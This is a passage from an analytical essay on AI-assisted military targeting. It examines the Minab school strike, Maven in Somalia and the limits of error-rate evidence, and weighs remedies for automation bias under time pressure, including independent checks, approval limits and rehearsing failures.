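Later that month, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter cited Minab and another public report, which described an aborted operation to intercept a target. That operation may have been based on false intelligence generated by AI. The intelligence had come from Special Operations Command Pacific. The senators also asked whether there had been other significant undisclosed failures.

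### How much hurry explains at Minab

The claims about time pressure at Minab rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Reported consistently by many news organisations |
| The school had stood apart from the base for about ten years | Satellite images |
| Staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars | Bloomberg's anonymous sources |
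| Software cut work on target lists from hours to minutes | Bloomberg's anonymous sources |
| Someone skipped a check on this building because of the hurry | Inference |
| A longer review would have found the school | Inference |

The best evidence against the two inferences is that staff reviewed the building several times over the years, when they had no assault to prepare, and still left the entry unchanged. The analyst's note was still not in the database after seven years without a deadline.

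The staff also had a last chance to catch the error in the final days before the strike. Albergotti's sources said people would normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a closer comparison of images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. Commanders can also use an optional procedure to check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip this procedure on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established whether Central Command used it. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had not yet determined who failed to verify the data.

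A useful check would not have taken long. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets to look at a current image and search the web for the address would have taken 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20. Reviewers would have missed some sites, and some targets need far more than ten minutes. But this school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Shanahan, formerly of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

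Staff cuts had removed some of the people most likely to make such a check. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. Ten people dividing up the first day's 1,000 targets would have had about 14 minutes per target, ten times as long as one person working alone. Losing specialists can therefore look like a shortage of time, even if the commander's schedule hasn't changed.

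Hawkins's argument covers hurried commanders and commanders who could never have checked. Minab seems to fit neither description well. The check was easy and reasonably quick, but the staff apparently assumed that someone or something had already done it. A faster decision cycle makes that assumption more tempting. Slowing the cycle would have saved the school only if somebody had used the time to look beyond the database.

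### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Shabibi studied a whole campaign for Airwars because single disasters cannot show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. The Pentagon introduced Maven's models at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, which makes it possible to compare American strikes before and after that date. Civilian harm increased after the models were introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that they had reduced it.

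The comparison is seriously limited because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so some of those after December 2017 may have involved no AI. President Trump had also loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes grew. For example, if strikes rose from 20 a year to 60 and civilian deaths from 10 to 30, deaths would triple but the average per strike would stay the same. A fairer test would compare harm per strike with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

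Somalia may also be unrepresentative. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration there, called it "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. The early models also worked poorly, and analysts stopped using them. The analysis therefore can't establish that Maven caused the rise, and it doesn't test Hawkins's argument because it doesn't measure how long anyone had to decide. It is more useful against people who claim that AI has already made strikes safer, since they should be able to name a campaign in which it did.

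### Why failures give no error rate

At least three of these cases involved both haste and a fact that could have stopped the attack but either did not reach the person deciding or made no impression on them.

| Case | The decisive fact | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The aircraft was climbing | On the ship's own displays |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Friendly aircraft were returning by that route | With units the crew had no direct link to |
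| Lavender, if the reports are right | Who the man was | Possibly in other intelligence about him |
| Minab | The building was a school | In a disconnected intelligence tool and on the web |

The missing link was different in each case. Better displays might have helped on the Vincennes, as might a working radio link in Kuwait and a connected database at Minab. More time would have helped mainly by giving people a chance to make the link. Hindsight makes these cases look simpler than they were, because nobody reviews successful strikes to count the contradictory notes that turned out not to matter.

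The cases also can't show how often misunderstanding leads to a mistaken attack. Patriot batteries in Iraq fired at nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) were mistaken. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The first rate matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a warning, and the second matters more to a pilot.

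The Minab strike is one known mistake among 1,000 targets, which would be an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but the true number of errors is uncertain. The world learned of this one because more than 100 children died in a building that satellites had photographed for years. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never have come to light. Klare notes that the White House described all of the more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days as legitimate, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

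Mistakes that people catch are even harder to count, because they are unlikely to prompt an inquiry. Talbert describes a training exercise in which software tracking people on hotel cameras lost track of a man who lowered his head and left by a side door. After a later sensor report suggested he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. To catch the mistake, the analyst needed both time and a reason to doubt the software, and had them in this case.

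An error rate for hurried decisions made with AI would also need a baseline. In an earlier investigation, The New York Times obtained the American military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014, which showed flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces struck a building after watching a man drag into it an "unknown heavy object" that was actually a child. With AI, some staffs may be making the same kinds of mistakes faster, while others may be making fewer mistakes per strike but carrying out many more strikes. To find out which, investigators would need a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about, and the recommendations that commanders rejected.

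## Ways to keep understanding when time is short

Commanders have to decide how to check AI recommendations long before anyone can measure how often hurried decisions go wrong. Most remedies either move the checking to a time when nobody is rushed or use the available minutes for the checks most likely to expose an error. The law of war also requires a minimum amount of checking, which depends partly on how much time there is.

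### What the rules require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. The United States never ratified the protocol, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, points out that customary law also requires feasible precautions, and requires forces to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military.

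States generally treat a precaution as feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew with a minute before a missile lands is therefore allowed to check less than a staff planning next week's strikes. The treaty leaves open whether the same allowance applies when attackers cause the time pressure themselves, for example by setting a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

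It seems unfair to judge a reviewer who had 72 seconds by what an hour would have revealed. But if a self-imposed pace counted fully in judging what was feasible, a headquarters could reduce its legal duty just by speeding up. The wording of Article 57 suggests a solution, because it covers people who plan attacks as well as people who decide on them. Whoever set the pace could have assigned more reviewers or fewer targets, and would have to show why neither was feasible. The time pressure might then excuse the reviewer without excusing the headquarters that created it.

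Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that where forces use AI in targeting, the duty to verify must include making sure the system itself is accurate and reliable. If so, a commander must meet part of that duty before the operation, because nobody can test a system in two minutes.

American policy is less specific. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not cover software that only makes recommendations. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, even the directive's intended scope is disputed because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

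In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and engagement recommendations, which would presumably include Maven. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on Pentagon plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Creating it would not by itself change how much judgment a commander must exercise.

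The rule closest to Hawkins's concern is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed. These states agreed to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits well enough to make sound judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This applies to both the colonel who approves a strike and the lieutenant at the screen. The declaration is not legally binding, and it includes no test of what trainees have learned.

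### Limits set before the operation

Commanders have less to work out under pressure if they have decided in advance when not to follow an agent. In the farmyard example, the staff could agree the day before that nobody will fire on a vehicle with a gap of more than two minutes in its track unless someone has recognised a launcher in current video. The eleven-minute gap would then stop the strike, and the commander would not need to know how the agent resumes a lost track. The staff might spend a day arguing over such rules, but applying one takes seconds if the software displays the gap.

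In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgments should remain human. He sees the closest precedent as automated air defences, which can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits people set beforehand.

That precedent is better evidence of speed than of accuracy. Patriot batteries also worked within preset limits, and they shot down friendly aircraft in a war that differed from the one their crews had prepared for. Some judgments also change too quickly to settle in advance. Summers notes that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A strike might anger a community whose help the coalition needs, and the policy adviser's answer could change within days.

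In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for unambiguous procedures that require a human to verify lethal actions. A reviewer could satisfy that requirement with a 20-second glance, so the procedure also needs to specify what the reviewer must look at.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A headquarters can also hide the agent's answer until someone has recorded their own. An analyst would watch the farmyard video without a label, enter "launcher", "farm truck" or "unsure", and only then see the score of 91. In Swaroop's puzzles, people who worked this way overrelied less on the AI under time pressure but took longer. Mastrianni and colleagues note that this approach can make people less willing to accept advice, right or wrong, and that users have found such systems less useful.

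Their own experiment with emergency clinicians shows both effects. Clinicians heard spoken reports, averaging 91 seconds each, on 12 injured children. After each report, they had 30 more seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In half the cases, an AI recommendation appeared after the report had ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations wrong. Clinicians often answered while the report was still running, so many had made up their minds before they saw the advice.

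When clinicians had answered correctly before seeing a wrong recommendation, they kept 29 answers and changed two. When they had answered incorrectly before seeing a correct recommendation, they kept 51 and changed 15. Judging first seems to have protected them well against bad advice, but they also kept more than three-quarters of their wrong answers after seeing correct advice. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to answer early or late, so the clinicians who answered early may have been surer of themselves.

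The method is hard to use in targeting because asking an analyst to look at the farm already suggests that the agent flagged it. The headquarters could mix in scenes that the agent did not flag, so that a request to look no longer implied a target. Adding 25 such scenes to 100 flagged ones would increase the analyst's work by a quarter. Under heavy pressure, analysts might also enter "unsure" every time to see the label sooner.

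### Information in place of a recommendation

Another approach is for the AI to organise the evidence without giving its conclusion. The commander would see the video, a map of the track with its gap, and the date when someone last confirmed who lived at the farm, but not the words "rocket launcher".

The trauma experiment tested this too. In three cases clinicians had no AI. In three others, a screen collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same screen added recommendations at the end. The researchers analysed 816 decisions and calculated odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means better odds of a correct decision:

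| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone, compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Without AI, clinicians were right about 55 per cent of the time. For someone at that level, an odds ratio of 1.80 would mean being right about 69 per cent of the time. The researchers found no sign that either display slowed people down.

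The results don't establish that information alone is useless or that the recommendation is what helps. The interval for information alone is wide enough to include a substantial benefit, and the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. Also, among final answers that clinicians chose during the spoken report, before any recommendation was on screen, 64 per cent were right in the cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in the cases with information alone, even though the displays worked the same way up to that point. Some clinicians later corrected wrong early answers, which removed those answers from the 64 per cent group, but there were probably too few such corrections to explain the whole gap.

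Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared giving people information about the task with explaining the AI's choice to them. Online, 180 participants planned a spacecraft's descent and landing with an AI that was sometimes wrong. The first group saw only the AI's suggestion. The second also saw information about the conditions the AI had to work with, the third a one-sentence explanation of the AI's choice, and the fourth both.

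Participants agreed with the AI about equally often in their final decisions whether they saw information or explanations. But those who saw the information were less inclined to overrely on the AI and better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong, which a commander needs to know. Both information and explanations increased mental demand equally, and the added demand might matter more to a tired officer than to a volunteer at home.

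Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The data for the group with no help and the group given information came from the researchers' earlier experiments, so they did not randomly assign all 180 people to groups at the same time. The explanations also always supported the AI's suggestion, even when it was wrong, and explanations that admitted doubt might have done better.

Even without a recommendation, the software influences the commander because it still selects what appears on the screen. A surgical resident in the trauma experiment worried that the display could emphasise the wrong finding or play down information that nobody had supplied. If the farmyard display has no space for the family's return, the commander may never think to ask about it.

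### More time for uncertain cases

A staff that can't study every recommendation could focus on the ones the agent is least sure about. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, which gave 479 people the same student-prediction task as the first. Participants saw three facts about each student that the AI did not have, such as weekly hours of study, so they had some chance of catching its errors. The AI was unsure about 20 of the 40 students and confident about the rest.

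| Group | Seconds per student | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

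The AI alone was right 60 per cent of the time. Shifting time to the cases where the AI was uncertain had almost no effect by itself. When participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, they corrected more of the errors it made with low confidence, but their overall accuracy was about the same as in the other groups. The experiment had no group that saw the confidence labels and had equal time for every student, so the labels alone may explain the extra corrections.

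When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people who never saw the prediction were right 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best group that saw it. Both groups had 25 seconds for these cases. The extra time and the label recovered only part of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the prediction. A headquarters might do better to withhold an agent's answer when the agent's confidence is low.

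The policy also had a side effect. Participants who got more time to decide only when the AI was unsure, and weren't told why, agreed with it less often when it was confident. The researchers suspect that these participants came to underestimate the AI.

Rastogi and colleagues proved that giving people the minimum time on cases where the AI is confident is the best policy, but only if more time never lowers accuracy when the AI is uncertain and never raises it when the AI is confident. The second condition fails when the AI is confidently wrong and a person with more time could notice the error. In the experiment, the AI was right on only 70 per cent of the cases it was confident about, so six of its 16 errors were among the cases given ten seconds. The researchers recommend some minimum time for every case because the AI's confidence may be misleading.

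A hypothetical headquarters shows how much depends on this. Its agent makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and the staff have 200 reviewer-minutes. They could spend two minutes on each recommendation, or ten minutes on each of the 20 least certain and none on the rest. Suppose that a reviewer catches 15 per cent of errors in one minute, 30 per cent in two, 60 per cent in six and 80 per cent in ten. The table gives the expected number of errors caught:

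| How the staff spend 200 minutes | Eight of the ten errors are among the 20 least certain | Two of the ten errors are among the 20 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on each of 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ten minutes on each of the 20 least certain | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Six minutes on each of those 20, one minute on each of the other 80 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Concentrating the time on the 20 least certain recommendations more than doubles the number of errors caught if low confidence is a good guide to the agent's errors, but nearly halves it if the agent is usually confident when it is wrong. With these catch rates, concentrating the time increases the number caught only if more than about 38 per cent of the errors are among those 20. The mixed plan offers a smaller gain but risks a smaller loss, so it is a sensible choice for a staff that has never compared the agent's confidence with its results.

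Whether to concentrate on uncertain cases also depends on the catch rates. If two minutes were enough to catch 60 per cent of errors, concentrating would be worthwhile only if at least three-quarters of the errors were among the uncertain cases. Some of the most useful checks, such as reading the date on a record, take seconds, and a staff should do them for every target. If a database lists a school as a naval base, software is unlikely to mark the target as uncertain, so a staff that reviewed only uncertain cases could have skipped Minab.

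### Rehearsing failures

Exercises can give people experience of an agent's errors before those errors kill anyone. If an agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, its user would need about 200 cases to see ten errors, which would take almost seven hours at two minutes per case. An exercise that made a quarter of the advice wrong would need only 40 cases and 80 minutes. The trainers would also reveal the right answers. Jones's students learned almost nothing about which assistant to resist when they weren't given the right answers.

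The evidence for rehearsal is mostly indirect. Paramedics under stress kept to the steps they had practised, which suggests that officers could learn to ask about a lost track by habit. But practice can also teach the wrong habit. In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues wanted participants to anchor on the AI, so they chose practice cases in which it was right 85 per cent of the time. An army that rehearses only with software that works unintentionally encourages its officers to anchor on it too.

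Officers who have just seen a quarter of the advice fail in rehearsal may also reject too much from an agent that is usually right, so trainers need to tell them the real error rate. Trainers also need to vary the errors, because a staff that has practised only with lost tracks may learn to spot them but still overlook an outdated database entry. Rehearsal takes no time during the operation, but new software may fail in new ways, so a force that replaces its models every few months would have to keep repeating it.

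### A limit on approvals

A headquarters could limit how many strikes one person may approve in a shift. With a limit of 40 in eight hours, a reviewer would have an average of 12 minutes for each.

Limiting each reviewer to 40 approvals a day would require few reviewers. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 342 a day, which would take nine reviewers. A day with 1,000 targets would take 25. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system had over 100,000 users by September, up from about 50,000 in January. Few of them will be qualified to approve a strike, but a force that can double its number of users in eight months can presumably train a few dozen more reviewers. Every approval may also need a lawyer and a commander, and a limit on analysts would not reduce their workload.

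The case for a limit is based on this sort of arithmetic rather than on trials, and it holds only if people use the time. At the 20-second pace reported from Gaza, which The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) also describes, a reviewer could use up all 40 approvals in about 13 minutes. The limit would therefore need a minimum time per case, and even then a reviewer could open the file without reading it. It would also need an exception for an incoming attack, which a headquarters that wanted more targets would be tempted to use often.

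### A second check

The changes Central Command made after Minab rely heavily on added software checks. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

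These changes address what reportedly went wrong. Some staff had expected Maven to detect old intelligence, and now it is supposed to. But it still cannot correct the military's official databases, so if Maven flags a school and nobody fixes the entry, the same building can appear on the next list. The Pentagon has not published figures on how many errors the new version catches.

The software provides an independent check only if it compares the record with data from a separate source. A second program adds little if it reads the same database, and the same applies to the several systems that Hill and Blair would compare. Two copies of the same model, only one of which had access to current imagery, would be a better check than two different models reading the same data. According to Defense One (2026), Central Command apparently failed to check data from the Defense Intelligence Agency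 against data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

Public sources can provide an independent check. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 sites with ten false entries, rereading the same database would catch none of the errors. A comparison with public maps might catch seven, but also flag about 50 correct entries (5 per cent). Reviewing these 57 sites for ten minutes each would take nine and a half hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000.

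Three false entries would still get through, and the staff might be less likely to notice them, because people who know that software checks for schools may stop looking for them. The enemy could also label a barracks as a clinic on a public map, and a reviewer who learned of such tricks might start dismissing real clinics. The staff therefore need to know which sources the check uses and how often it misses, as they do for the agent that recommended the target.

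A person can also be an independent check if they start from the evidence. An officer who reads the first reviewer's conclusion before opening the file is anchored to that conclusion. To avoid this, the headquarters could give the second officer the location and the imagery but not the label. This would roughly double the human review time, so the headquarters might do it only for strikes near homes.

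### When delay costs lives

An obvious objection to all this checking is that the delay can lead to deaths. While a commander asks about a track, the launcher may drive away and fire on a town. Holding fire led to deaths on the USS Stark. A force that checks everything may also fight a longer war, with more deaths on both sides.

The objection is strongest when the enemy sets the deadline, as with an incoming missile, soldiers under fire or a launcher about to move. Suppose the agent issues 100 warnings like the one at the farm, 80 about real launchers and 20 about farm trucks. Two more minutes of checking might spare ten of the trucks but let eight launchers escape. If each launcher would probably kill dozens of people in a city, a commander could reasonably decide against the extra checking. Mastrianni and colleagues accept a similar point in medicine, suggesting that where slow decisions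 are already harming patients, the AI may have to give its recommendation before the clinician has formed a view.

The reason to hurry is much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for years. Checking it again takes minutes, and the staff can do most of this checking before the war starts, even if surprise requires hundreds of strikes in one night. A headquarters' own quota is an even weaker reason to hurry, because the headquarters can change it.

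The claim that speed shortens wars also needs evidence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped strike the 13,000 targets. He also said the department has tended to underestimate how long wars last. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war can't show that slower targeting would have worked better, but it weakens the case for accepting more mistakes in exchange for a quick victory.

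The same distinction applies to suspending a system after a disaster. The article on a civilian stop rule proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension in comparable missions and an independent review. The idea comes from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. Switching off Maven everywhere could endanger troops who depend on it for warning of an attack, but suspending it for planned strikes on buildings would mainly delay those strikes.
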